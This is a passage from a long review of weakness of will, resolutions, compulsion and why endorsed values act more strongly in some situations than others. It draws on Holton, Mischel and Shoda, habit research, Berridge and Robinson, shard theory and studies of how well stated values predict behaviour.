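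The obvious remedy is to give up P2. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) recommends this, arguing that Davidson only rephrases the problem. It proposes a subtler connection between judgement and desire. Alfred Mele likewise argues that the strength of a person's desire for something may not match how good she thinks it is, particularly when the reward is close. We would expect this if activation can change while endorsement stays the same. But judgement and motivation must still be connected. As Hare observed, if judging something best had no special tie to motivation, drinking against one's judgement would be no odder than picking up one stone while thinking another the roundest on the beach. It seems enough to say that judging something best normally motivates people to do it, but that a craving, a low mood or tiredness can prevent this.

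Davidson's claim that akrasia is always irrational is also open to doubt. Arpaly describes Emily, a chemistry student who has always thought she should finish her doctorate. She is increasingly restless and sad, and her talents lie elsewhere, but each time she reviews the question she discounts these signs and decides to carry on. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgement but in line with most of what she knows and wants. Defenders of the traditional view reply that her reasoning is still faulty, because she has ignored her own conclusion. Both points seem right, since her judgement was wrong and her reasoning also broke down when she ignored it.

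### Judgement shift

Holton thinks philosophers have concentrated on the wrong failure. He defines weakness of will as the "unreasonable revision" of a resolution, as quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. The revision has to be unreasonable because some resolutions should be broken. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he imagines a person who resolves, out of mere curiosity, to drink nothing for two days. If she is desperately thirsty after one day and still refuses water, she is stubborn rather than strong-willed.

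Holton first claimed that ordinary people use "weakness of will" to mean revising a resolution too readily. *What in the world is weakness of will?*, a later paper he co-wrote, calls that claim rash. It notes that people who act against their judgement typically also revise a resolution too readily, which helps explain why the two are easily confused.

Davidson's puzzle doesn't arise when a person's judgement shifts under temptation, as the evening worker's does. She may endorse her work as much as ever, but her view about tonight has changed, so she can neglect a value she still endorses without acting against her judgement at the time.

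Holton's main evidence that temptation works this way is an experiment by the psychologists Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller. Children could wait for the sweet they liked better, or ring a bell and have the other one immediately. According to Metapsychology's review of Holton's book, children who thought the two sweets were close in value tended to think less of the one they were waiting for when the immediate one was made especially tempting. Holton suggests that the children's attention became fixed on the immediate sweet, which gave them a strong urge to ring the bell. In his view, they then realised they would probably give in, and lowered their opinion of the sweet they were waiting for so they wouldn't have to see themselves as choosing the worse one.

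The finding doesn't establish that sequence. The children might have come to like the better sweet less first, and felt the urge as a result. The finding also concerns how much they liked two sweets, which is quite different from an adult's judgement about how to spend an evening. And Holton notes that the effect appeared only when the rewards were comparable. When the delayed reward was much better, thinking about it seemed to strengthen children's resolve. The effect could still apply to serious temptations. A smoker doesn't think that her health and a cigarette are close in value, but, as Holton says, she can tell herself that no single cigarette will do much harm, which makes the options close each time.

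Holton also draws on Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one cookie at once or two if they waited for an adult to return. Children who could see the cookies were far worse at waiting, whether they saw the one or the two. Those who lasted longest covered their eyes, sang, occasionally whispered "I'm waiting for the two cookies", or, in one case, took a nap. He thinks that the sight of the cookies made children reconsider, while a brief reminder of the plan did not. The results fit that idea, but also the simpler one that looking at a cookie makes a child want it more.

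Finally, Holton argues that people resist temptation by using willpower, which tires like a muscle. In one study, people who had made themselves eat radishes while chocolates were available later gave up sooner on a puzzle. This is now his weakest evidence, because psychologists have increasingly questioned the muscle model. Even then, he conceded that these studies don't show that willpower works by stopping people from reconsidering their resolutions.

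### Is it rational to keep a resolution when one's judgement has changed?

Holton describes a young, healthy smoker who has good reason to quit soon. This morning's cigarette would do her almost no harm and would help her start the day well. She may as well smoke it if she has resolved to quit next week, but not if she has resolved to quit today. The resolution alone seems to decide whether she should smoke it, which looks suspicious, because if merely intending to do something gave people a reason to do it, they could give themselves a reason to do anything. Bratman calls creating reasons in this way *bootstrapping*.

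Sun (2023), in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, accepts that a resolution gives a person a new reason to act, much as a promise does. Holton prefers to say that it gives her a reason not to reopen the question. The smoker might correctly decide to have the cigarette if she reconsidered, but she has good reason not to reconsider. His justification is practical, since people who leave their resolutions alone tend to do better by their own long-term goals. He compares people who keep their resolutions this way to people ruled by a god who punishes every correct long division. It would be irrational for them to train themselves to get the answers wrong, but sensible to avoid doing long division.

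Still, it is sometimes reasonable to reconsider a resolution. *Resolution and Resolve* (Bruxvoort, 2023) quotes Holton's guidelines, under which people can reasonably reconsider if their original reasons no longer hold, if circumstances differ importantly from what they expected, or if they made a serious mistake. It is reasonable not to reconsider when they face the very temptation the resolution was made for, or when their judgement is likely to be worse than it was at the start.

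But suppose the evening worker now thinks that the film would be better. If she works anyway, she acts against her present judgement, so Holton seems to recommend akrasia as a cure for weakness of will. He replies that a resolute person doesn't form that judgement. She may think about the film and feel its attraction without ranking it above working, and such a ranking, he says, doesn't simply "arrive unbidden". Sarah Paul doubts that anyone can stay in this state for long. The worker would have to remember her reasons for working, notice how weak they now seem, and still treat the matter as closed. Paul thinks this comes close to bad faith.

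Karniol and Miller's findings are also a problem for the reply, because the children apparently came to think less of the better sweet without deciding to reconsider anything. Bruxvoort makes the related criticism that Holton's account of how the children gave in includes no moment of reconsideration for a resolution to block. Holton's defence therefore works best for someone who notices early that she is starting to waver.

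Someone whose judgement has already shifted needs a different defence. The philosopher Brian Hedden, cited in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016), suggests that if a person knows her intentions are usually sensible and her urges to reconsider often come from temptation, it is rational for her not to reconsider unless she has strong evidence that this time is different. If the worker takes into account what she is like at eight in the evening, she may conclude that working is best after all, even though the film still looks better.

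Alison McIntyre argues that a person who gives in while admitting that she shouldn't has usually done better than one who rationalises, because the first has at least kept a clear view of her reasons. If akrasia alone were irrational, the worker could avoid being irrational by persuading herself that she deserved a film, which McIntyre finds implausible.

### What does a resolution need to withstand temptation?

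Holton describes a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let anything deflect the first. Liberman objects that whatever threatens the first intention also threatens the second. When someone who has resolved not to eat doughnuts sees one, it looks to her as if she has a reason to eat it, and so a reason to intend to eat it. She can't consistently intend both to eat it and not to, so she seems to have a reason to drop her original intention. She can't sensibly drop it without reconsidering it. But she also intends not to reconsider, and reconsidering against that intention would itself be a kind of akrasia. So she seems to have an equally strong reason to drop the second intention. A third intention, to protect the second, would fail in the same way.

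Liberman proposes that a resolution is instead an intention together with a *desire* not to reconsider it. Acting against a desire is not in itself irrational, as when people file their taxes, so the argument fails at its last step. The woman can feel that she has reason to reconsider without feeling that she must give up her desire not to. Her concern to be someone who carries out her plans can also support that desire.

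Bruxvoort replies that a craving can crowd out this desire just as it crowds out others. Caring about being effective also doesn't require keeping every resolution, since a runner who never departs from her training plan is likely to injure herself. Liberman shows that consistency wouldn't force the doughnut-lover to give up her desire. But that doesn't establish that the desire will be strong enough on the day, and Liberman accepts that resolutions sometimes fail.

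Bruxvoort herself thinks both accounts misunderstand temptation. She argues that a tempting desire presents people with reasons and makes those reasons vivid. If desire simply swept people along, they would be bystanders to their own actions. For example, Bri has resolved to eat at home all weekend to save money, and then a friend invites her to her favourite restaurant. If Bri weighs her reasons at that moment, she will probably go, because the food and the company are much easier to picture than her savings. Bruxvoort thinks Bri needs a virtue she calls *resolve*. A resolute person keeps the long view in mind and has largely come to want what she has resolved to do. Someone who wants to become a runner might start by playing her favourite dance music as she runs, and pay attention to what is good about running until she enjoys it for itself. This is a plausible plan for the next year, but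 it won't help Bri much tonight. Bruxvoort allows that, in the short run, people may sometimes have to ignore their tempting thoughts.

A person can fail to carry out a decision without ever reconsidering it. In *How Temptation Works*, Schwenkler (2024) describes deciding to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. He answers some emails, gets coffee, writes two rough paragraphs, deletes one, consults a colleague, and reformats his bibliography. By noon he has added only a paragraph and a footnote. He gives in to his desire not to write, but he never takes back his decision, and each thing he does seems appropriate at the time. This is possible because he has decided what to finish but not exactly what to do at each moment. Values usually leave even more open about how to act. For example, a father who has decided to stop yelling at his children can tell himself that he is only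 raising his voice.

### Weakness and compulsion

Some people who act against what they endorse seem to be compelled rather than weak, and we usually don't blame them. On the standard view, a compelled person couldn't have resisted her desire, while a weak-willed person could have. This distinction is hard to apply because people rarely find out how much longer they could have resisted. Holton compares most lapses to letting go of a handgrip exerciser. The hand aches more and more until the person stops, but she could probably have managed a few more seconds for a large sum of money. If he is right, most lapses count as weakness on the standard view, however hard it was to resist.

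Gorman's *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?* proposes a different test, based on the person's attitude to the desire that moved her. Suppose she had reflected on the desire at that moment, in the same frame of mind. She was weak-willed if she would have given some weight to acting on it, for some purpose besides getting rid of it, and this is suitably connected to why she acted. She was compelled if the desire moved her by sheer force, or if she acted only to make it go away. A student who goes to a party instead of revising is weak-willed because part of her approves of having fun. The approval can be slight and brief. A tennis player who throws her racquet in frustration would probably give the urge some weight if she reflected in the heat of the moment, even though she wouldn't an hour later.

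On this view, a compulsion can be fairly easy to resist. Gorman imagines a woman with Tourette syndrome who feels an urge to utter a slur, although she has no hostility towards the people it insults. She could hold it in until she is out of earshot, but this would be uncomfortable, and she doesn't. She isn't responsible for the slur as a bigot would be, but she may be responsible for failing to delay it. This seems fairer than excusing her completely or treating her like a bigot.

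The test is less convincing for someone who drinks almost entirely to end a craving, but also to relax. Gorman has to call her weak-willed, while conceding that her action may be more compulsive than most. Gorman also warns that some standard examples of compulsion may not involve acting against one's judgement. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who keeps checking the oven may believe she is preventing a fire.

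The two tests suit different purposes. To judge whether an action reflects badly on someone, it makes sense to ask whether any part of her approved of it. To avoid doing it again, she needs to know how hard it is to resist. A drinker who can hardly ever stop after the first glass has to avoid that glass, whether or not some part of her approves of the second.

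## Why would a value be stronger in some situations than in others?

The drinker who has to avoid the first glass may find this easy at lunch with her mother and very hard at a birthday party the same evening. She endorses staying sober equally at both, but the situation changes how active that value is and how strong her impulse to drink is.

Researchers explain such changes in different ways. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda focus on how a person interprets a situation, habit theorists on what she has repeatedly done in it, and Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson on the rewards she has learned to associate with things around her. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who developed their theory for research on aligning AI with human values, treat values themselves as learned responses to situations. Each explanation may be right about some acts, but they often lead to different predictions about the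 same act.

### Stable patterns of "if" and "then"

Psychologists once expected a person's traits to show up nearly everywhere, so that a conscientious boy would be more conscientious than other boys in class, at dinner and on the football field. In 1929, Theodore Newcomb studied 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp and found that how outgoing a boy was in one situation only weakly predicted how outgoing he was in another. Walter Mischel collected many similar results in a 1968 book, which started a long dispute about whether traits explain much of people's behavior.

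In 1995, Mischel and Shoda argued that how a person's behaviour varies across situations is part of her personality. They describe the mind as a network of "units", which include ways of interpreting events, expectations, feelings, goals, values and plans. People differ in how easily each unit becomes active, and in which units activate or suppress which others. For example, a boy hears laughter behind him and takes it as mockery. He expects humiliation and gets angry, and a plan to hit back comes to mind before his wish to stay out of trouble does. Another boy with the same wish assumes someone has told a joke. Because the network is fairly stable, the theory predicts that each boy will react in much the same way next time, and so will have a lasting "if this situation, then that behaviour" profile.

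Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright tested this in a 1994 study at a summer camp for children with emotional and behavioural problems. Over six weeks, observers recorded more than 150 hours of behaviour per child. They noted how each child responded when a peer approached in a friendly way, teased them or provoked them, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. Most children are more aggressive when someone teases them, so the researchers compared each child with the camp average in each situation. They then divided each child's encounters into two sets and checked whether the child's profile across situations was similar in both.

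The profiles matched better than chance would predict, though far from perfectly, and they matched more closely for some kinds of behaviour than for others. Macmillan's textbook figure *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children* shows two children who were about equally aggressive overall but became aggressive in very different situations. A counsellor who knew only their averages would have treated them alike. If the counsellor knew that one boy shouted at adults who warned him but gave in to peers who threatened him, the counsellor could try something other than a warning.

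Psychologists now widely accept that people vary across situations in stable ways, an idea that went against prevailing views when Mischel proposed it, according to *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves*, a 2016 review. The review applies the idea to close relationships. A new acquaintance who resembles someone important can bring back feelings and behaviour from the earlier relationship. A woman who values patience might be patient with everyone at work except the manager who sounds like her father.

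However, a stable profile doesn't show what produces it, so the camp study is better evidence for the pattern than for the network behind it. The boy might shout at adults because he interprets a warning as contempt, or because he has shouted at them so often that he now does it automatically.

### How often and when

William Fleeson describes the same variation differently, treating a trait as a distribution of momentary states. He drew this conclusion from research published in 2001, in which he asked people several times a day, for about two weeks, how they had behaved in the past hour. A typical person's behavior varied widely, and even quiet people were sometimes talkative, but a person's average in one week closely matched their average in the next. In his account, an extravert spends more time in outgoing states than other people do, but may still barely speak on some evenings.

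*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* presents Fleeson's whole trait theory and Mischel and Shoda's system as two influential frameworks that make situations central to personality. Applied to an endorsed value, whole trait theory describes how often a person acts on it, while Mischel and Shoda's system describes in which situations she does. Suppose two shoppers each resist sweets on nine trips out of ten. One slips at no particular time, and the other slips only after visiting her ex-husband. Their distributions are the same, but only the second shopper has a profile she can plan around. Fleeson's later work also includes interpretations and goals among the causes of momentary states, so the two theories are now more complementary than opposed.

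### Habits that outlast their purpose

The man who clears his plate while talking to his neighbour doesn't seem to be interpreting anything. He is acting out of habit.

Habits usually begin with a goal. As a boy, he may have finished his potatoes because he was hungry or because his parents praised him. Each time, he associated finishing a little more strongly with whatever was regularly present, such as the table, the plate and people talking. After enough repetitions, seeing the food on the plate was enough to make him eat it, even when he wasn't hungry or looking for praise. As a man, he can change his mind about overeating in an afternoon and still have the habit years later.

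The standard laboratory test for a habit is to make the outcome worthless and see whether the behaviour continues. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, then make it ill after it eats the food so that it no longer wants it. Rats with a little training then press less, but those with a great deal of training may press almost as much as before. Researchers have had more trouble creating such habits in people simply by training them for longer.

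Habit theory predicts that the strength of a response depends more on how often someone has performed it, and how stable the surroundings were, than on how much they now want the result. It also predicts that a change of surroundings will disrupt both good and bad habits. The man might leave half his dinner at a picnic, and the runner who gets outside before he has thought about it might stay in bed at a hotel.

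In this account, a value has less influence in a familiar setting because the person acts before she might consult it, not because the setting weakens the value directly. That fits the example of the potatoes well but the birthday party badly, because the drinker there may never have been in that house before, and she may want a glass intensely and argue with herself about it for an hour.

### Wanting without liking

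Berridge and Robinson's theory of that kind of pull distinguishes how much pleasure someone gets from a thing ("liking") from how strongly she feels drawn to it ("wanting"). They put "wanting" in quotation marks to separate it from a considered desire. *Incentive salience* is the quality that makes a reward, or a cue for it, grab her attention and attract her in this way. "Liking" and "wanting" usually go together, but Berridge and Robinson argue that they depend on partly different brain systems.

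Their evidence comes largely from rodents. A rat that tastes sugar licks its lips, much as a human baby does, and researchers use such reactions to measure liking. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, will starve in front of food unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips normally when they taste sugar. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for a sweet reward but show no more pleasure when they get it.

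How strongly a cue attracts someone depends on what she has learned and on the state she is in. A 2009 model by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues expresses this as

$$V(s_t) = \tilde{r}(r_t, \kappa_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the pull of the present cue, and $r_t$ is the reward the animal has learned to associate with it. The factor $\kappa_t$ stands for the animal's present state, such as hunger or the effect of a drug, and $\tilde{r}$ is the learned reward adjusted for that state. The last term adds the value of what usually comes next, which $\gamma$ discounts because it comes later. In the simplest version, $\tilde{r}$ is $\kappa_t$ times $r_t$. If hunger raises $\kappa_t$ from 1 to 2, the first term doubles, although the animal has learned nothing new about the food.

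Mike Robinson and Berridge showed an extreme case in 2013. They taught rats that when a lever appeared, a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea would follow, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies short of salt, a state the rats had never been in. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt again.

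Berridge and Robinson use the theory to explain why some addicts crave a drug they no longer much enjoy. Repeated use can leave the brain's wanting system oversensitive for years, so drug cues keep attracting the addict even as the pleasure fades. Frankfurt's unwilling addict might be in this position. His craving could be strong without being evidence of what he would enjoy, let alone of what he thinks is worth doing.

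The theory predicts that a cue will make a person want something even in unfamiliar places, that the wanting will vary with bodily state, and that it will sometimes exceed the pleasure the person expects. This is harder to test with people, because someone asked how much she wants a toffee will probably think about how much she would enjoy it. The theory also explains impulses better than it explains the values that oppose them. Seeing a toffee can make someone want it, but most endorsed values, such as being fair to one's sister, have no comparable object to see.

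### Shard theory

Pope and Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to cover both cravings and ideals. They use "value" to mean any influence on a person's decisions that past rewards have shaped and particular contexts activate, and they call such an influence a *shard*. In this sense, the shopper's craving is as much a value as her aim of eating less sugar. This definition is broader than one that requires a person to treat something as important when deciding how to act, since she may give her craving no importance.

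Their main example is a baby who gets some juice in her mouth. Because of her genes, her brain has circuits that treat sweetness as a reward. When the reward arrives, her brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that seem to have led to it, so she becomes more likely to grab a juice pouch in front of her. Later she learns to turn round for a pouch behind her, and then to go and find one. By then she has a concept of juice and can plan to get some when none is in sight. She wants the juice itself, not the reward signal. Pope makes this point on the podcast AXRP (2023), where he calls reward "the chisel that shapes those values".

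Other people can supply the reward too. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile and finds it rewarding. This strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time she comes to value the friendship, and that value is most active in situations like those where it formed.

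Usually several influences are active at once. The baby may see a pouch of juice on one side and an interesting adult on the other. Pope and Turner say that each influence "bids" for plans, meaning that it makes some plans more likely, in ways that worked before. For instance, a memory of drinking juice may come to her at the right moment because such memories have led to juice in the past. The bidding is a metaphor, and Pope and Turner don't specify how the brain combines the bids.

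A value may be strongest in the kinds of situations where acting on it has been most rewarding. For example, someone might ruin her best shoes pulling a child out of a pond, then throw away a charity's letter about children just as badly off. This could be because helping has mostly been rewarding for her when the person in need was in front of her.

### The sweets aisle and reflection

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, mentioned to Pope that people sometimes keep Oreos out of reach because they know they would want them if they saw them. Pope replied that this would be strange if a person placed one fixed value on eating an Oreo and another on being fit, because she could compare the two and would gain nothing by hiding the Oreos. (Some economic models do give a rational person a reason to hide them.) But it makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates one influence on her and thinking about her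 health activates another. While the second is active, it can lead her to keep the Oreos out of sight so that the first never becomes active.

The shopper's detour fits this description. Her aim has the advantage while she is planning because it is active then, and the craving has the advantage at the shelf for the same reason.

Shard theory treats reflective endorsement in a similar way. Pope says that picking something from a list of foods activates quick influences that depend on the senses, while asking what sort of person one wants to be activates more abstract ones, including influences on how a person thinks about her own motives. On this view, endorsing a value means that the influences active during such reflection favour its survival. The shopper endorses eating less sugar and disowns her craving because, when she thinks about her motives, she tends to make plans that would preserve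 the first and weaken the second.

This could explain why people often sound better than they act. Pope observes that it is easier to want to be a good person in the future than to be one in the circumstances that arise. But the account gives endorsement no special authority. Watson asked why a desire about desires should represent a person more than any other desire does, and he could ask the same about an influence that is active when she is thinking about herself. Pope and Turner don't need an answer to explain how endorsement works, but anyone who wants to call the detour *self*-government does, and will have to look for it outside their account.

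### When the balance changes

If rewards shape values, they can also change them. Turner defines *value drift* as a substantial change, caused by reinforcement, in the relative strength of the influences active in everyday situations. His simple example is cocaine, whose huge reward greatly strengthens whatever led the person to take it.

His more interesting example is an atheist who starts dating a religious man. She comes to value his happiness and his approval, and both would increase if she converted. She would reject an explicit plan to change her beliefs to please him. Instead she finds herself thinking that going to church with him would be respectful, and that she can always leave if she notices herself being persuaded. She enjoys the company there, each pleasant Sunday strengthens her attachment to the church, and she eventually comes to believe in God.

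This resembles the shift in the evening worker's judgement, except that it lasts. By the end, the woman may sincerely endorse her faith, so checking her values against her present reflection wouldn't reveal that anything had gone wrong. Nothing may have gone wrong, since Turner notes that drift can be good, as when someone learns to control his temper in anger management. But her reasons for going to church were chosen partly because they would not alarm her, which makes the example troubling.

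It isn't clear how that could happen. If all her values draw on the same picture of the world, a prediction of where the Sundays are leading should be as available to her atheism as to her wish for approval. Turner says he is unsure of the mechanism and suggests that some planning happens outside awareness. A simpler possibility is that nobody planned the conversion, even unconsciously, and she just kept taking small steps that none of her values strongly opposed.

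Turner has tried to use the theory on himself. When a friend praises something he has written, he deliberately dwells on the careful thinking that went into it, on what he calls a hunch that the pleasure will make him more inclined to think carefully and not just to seek praise.

### Is shard theory new, and could it be wrong?

When Filan asked whether the same shard can both suggest options and choose among them, Pope declined to say because there was no evidence favoring either answer.

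Some critics think the correct parts of shard theory are mostly old. Mischel and Shoda had already described networks of goals and feelings that situations activate, and they traced each person's network to her biology and history of learning. Neuroscientists have described even the lamprey, a primitive fish, as choosing between fleeing and mating through competing "bids" from different brain regions. Behavioural economists have long argued that people construct many of their preferences at the moment of choice. Turner replies that shard theory is a hypothesis about where such context-sensitive preferences come from, and about how simple learned influences build up into intelligent planning. That is a real difference of emphasis, but most of the theory's ideas already existed, and its new vocabulary makes it harder to see which claims psychologists have already tested.

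Others complain that the theory predicts too little. It has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a person. Turner concedes that it may have been a mistake to call it a "theory" at this stage, but insists that it rules some things out. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, many people obeyed an authoritative man in a lab coat who told them to give someone electric shocks. Turner expects this, because people have often been rewarded for deferring to such figures, but he would be surprised if they were as deferential around chihuahuas. Pope says on AXRP that the theory couldn't explain a widespread fear of tall sunflowers, because nothing in most people's past would have produced one. He grants that most of its successes are "retrodictions", or explanations of things people already knew.

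The chihuahua and sunflower examples show that the theory rules some things out, but almost any rival theory would rule them out too. In more realistic cases, it is easy to look back over someone's life and find a reward that would explain whatever she values now. A fair test would need to record the rewards first and then predict her values from them.

A further criticism is that the theory neglects *top-down control*, the ability to direct attention and action by one's goals instead of by whatever is most noticeable. A dieter can reach for the juice, remember the diet and take water instead. She can also adopt a value because of something she read, without ever having been rewarded for acting on it. When Pope suggested that abstract reflection rarely influences what people choose to eat, Filan raised a version of this problem, pointing out that he is a vegan who turns down meat he would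 find tasty. Pope answered that Filan is unusual, and that people may learn to prefer consistency in their moral beliefs, which could lead them to apply a principle from one case to another.

Pope replies more generally that a context can be a state of mind. For example, when a person notices herself thinking rudely, this may activate an influence that steers her towards kinder thoughts. This makes room for top-down control. But if any thought can count as a context, then a principle that someone applies everywhere is also "contextual", and the theory no longer predicts that values will vary much between situations. Pope's reply therefore makes the complaint about predictions harder to answer.

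One critic concluded from evidence of heritability that shard theory gives too much weight to learning. In a 2015 review of about fifty years of twin studies, Tinca Polderman and colleagues found that genetic differences accounted for roughly half of the variation in human traits on average, and other studies find moderate heritability for political and religious attitudes. Pope replied to the critic that he too would guess about half, since genes can affect what a person finds rewarding and how she learns. Turner adds that mathematical ability is heritable although nobody is born knowing algebra. These replies seem sound, but they mean that we can't use heritability figures to judge whether the theory is true.

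### What would tell the explanations apart?

Suppose the shopper has bought toffees in the same shop every Friday for years, and then a bad batch makes her so ill that the thought of them disgusts her. If she was buying them out of habit, she may still put a bag in her basket the next Friday when she is distracted, but not in a shop she has never visited. If she was buying them because of their incentive salience, then before the illness she should have been about as likely to buy them in an unfamiliar shop, and much more likely to buy them when hungry. If she bought them because Fridays meant "I have survived the week", seeing Fridays differently might be enough to stop her, even at the same shelf. That last result would support Mischel and Shoda's account, since a habit shouldn't respond so quickly to a new interpretation.

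Shard theory is harder to classify because it allows for both automatic responses and plans. The salt experiment is awkward for it, because past reward can't explain why the rats rushed to a lever that had never been followed by anything they liked. Pope and Turner could say that the need for salt works through innate circuits, which their theory permits. In that case, the influences a person has learned only partly explain why a pull is stronger today than yesterday.

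The theories also differ about what a year of detours would do. Shard theory suggests that the craving should lose influence, because nothing has rewarded it for a year while her other values have kept growing. Habit theory gives less reason for optimism, since a learned link can survive without use and become active again in the old surroundings. On Berridge and Robinson's account, the sight of the toffees might attract her as much as ever. Rats that have learned to take cocaine seek it more in response to drug cues after a month without it than after a day.

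## How well do endorsed values predict what people do?

If a value's influence varies with the situation, knowing what someone values may not help much in predicting what she will do on a particular day, though it may help in predicting how she spends a year. Psychologists have tested this mainly by comparing what people say they value with what they say they do. They have also run experiments to see whether people act differently after being reminded of a value or prompted to think hard about it.

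### Asking people what they value

Schwartz designed the most widely used values questionnaires. In one, respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. A recent version has 57 descriptions, three for each of 19 values. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) proposes a shorter list of ten values from Schwartz's theory because they cover motives that matter in religion, politics and work, which surveys had usually asked about separately.

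Most people rate most values as important, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings to see which values they put first. Another method is to make people choose between values. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) showed Australian adults 21 sets of five values and had them pick the most and least important in each set.

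Neither method requires people to consider whether they want to be guided by a value. A woman might report that pleasure matters a great deal to her, because it does, while wishing that it mattered less. She would get a high score for a value she doesn't endorse. A man might infer that tradition is important to him because he goes to church every Sunday, and then his answer would partly reflect the behaviour it is supposed to predict. People may also give the answer that makes them look good.

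The answers are as stable as we would expect endorsed values to be. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* surveyed the same people twice and found correlations of .71 to .78 between their earlier and later scores on four broad groups of values. If people were only reporting the values active at the moment, their answers would probably have changed more. A stated value is therefore a reasonable proxy for an endorsed one, though it can be inaccurate for any particular person.

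### How strong is the link?

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two measures have no straight-line relationship. If a value and a behaviour both follow a bell curve and correlate at .3, someone above the median on the value has about a 60% chance of being above the median on the behaviour, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Bardi and Schwartz compared ten values with common behaviours that express them. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviours. Hedonism, power, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and self-direction were moderately related, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. They suggest that social norms hide the influence of some values. Most people keep their promises to friends because others expect it, so those who care most about loyalty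 don't stand out. Taking up skydiving isn't expected of anyone, so it probably depends more on a person's own values.

The idea that norms weaken the link between values and behaviour is plausible, but a later study did not support it. In *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2017) studied 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States, who rated their own behaviour and a partner's. If norms weaken the link, it should be weaker for behaviours that nearly everyone engages in, but it did not vary with how common a behaviour was. The study did support another of Schwartz's ideas, that behaviour depends on the balance between the values that favour an act and those that oppose it. For example, knowing how much someone values pleasure, as well as tradition, helps predict whether she will go to church.

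The same study found that the link was no stronger for people who considered a value very important. But Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found that the links became stronger as people gave a value more importance, even for constrained behaviour such as the share of their spending that went on clothes. They used *quantile correlations*, which estimate how closely two measures move together near a chosen point in their distributions, such as the top tenth.

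Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, found the same pattern one and two years later. Near the 90th percentile of importance, valuing tradition correlated at .63 with traditional behaviour after one year and .66 after two. Near the 10th percentile, the correlations were .22 and .20. Tradition and universalism were also more strongly linked to charitable donations at high importance.

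It isn't clear why the studies disagree. Schwartz co-authored studies on both sides. Lee's and Lake's teams used forced choices, which separate a person's top priorities more finely than ratings do, so they may have detected something that the four-country study missed. But part of their pattern could also come from the behaviour itself. For example, if people who don't care about tradition never celebrate religious holidays, differences in how little they value it would barely show in their behaviour. Lee's and Lake's teams also share several members, so a replication by an unconnected group would help.

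A weak average correlation may understate how much people's highest priorities are connected to what they do. But that connection would not show that the values cause the behaviour. We would expect a correlation to last for two years if values guide people, but also if churchgoers keep going to church and keep describing themselves as traditional.

Most of this research also relies on people's reports of their own behaviour. Someone who thinks of herself as green may rate nature as important and remember recycling more often than she did. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Christine Kormos and Robert Gifford found that reports of environmental behaviour correlated at about .46 with objective measures of it. That is large by the standards of psychology, but it leaves almost four fifths of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other. Having a partner rate the behaviour helps, but partners also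 hear a good deal about what the person values.

### One act or a year of acts

Bardi and Schwartz chose behaviours because they should express values. For *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (2019), Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues instead gave 703 Polish people a general list of 209 activities, from ironing to gambling, and asked how often they had done each in the past year. Most correlations with values were weak. Some of the stronger ones were between tradition and listening to religious programmes (.37), between valuing one's own ideas and buying books (.32), and between hedonism and getting drunk (.26). Nine of the 19 values had no noticeable connection with any activity, partly because the list included little that people do at work or for their friends.

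The links were stronger when the researchers added up the ten activities most closely related to each value. The totals correlated with the values at between .25 and .45, with an average of .32. Some increase is expected, because the accidents that affect one act, such as rain or a missed bus, tend to cancel out over many. If each of *n* acts correlates at *r* with a value, and the acts correlate at *ρ* with each other, the total correlates with the value at

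$$R = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

If a value correlates .15 with each of ten acts, and the acts correlate .15 with one another, the value's correlation with their total (*R*) is .31. So a value that is almost useless for predicting one act can be moderately useful for predicting how a person acts over a year.

However, Skimina and colleagues picked the ten activities after seeing which ones correlated best, which inflates the totals. If a value had no connection with any of 209 activities, and the activities had none with each other, the ten best correlations in a sample of 703 people would still average about .09 by chance. By the same formula, with *ρ* at zero, the total of those ten activities would correlate with the value at about .28. The real activities overlap, which reduces the effect of chance, but the lowest of the reported totals may not mean much. The two highest,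 .45 for both tradition and valuing one's own ideas, are harder to attribute to chance.

### What matters in general and what matters during an act

In a second study, Skimina and colleagues used an app to prompt 374 Polish adults, most of them young women, seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants reported what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and whether they had chosen to do it. They also rated from 1 to 4 how important it had been to them during the activity to, for example, enjoy themselves, avoid danger or help people they cared about. They reported 13,873 activities.

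The researchers use *value trait* for how important a value is to someone in general, and *value state* for how important it is to her as a guide to a particular act. Traits are close to what the questionnaires measure, while states are closer to activation. However, people can only report the influences they notice.

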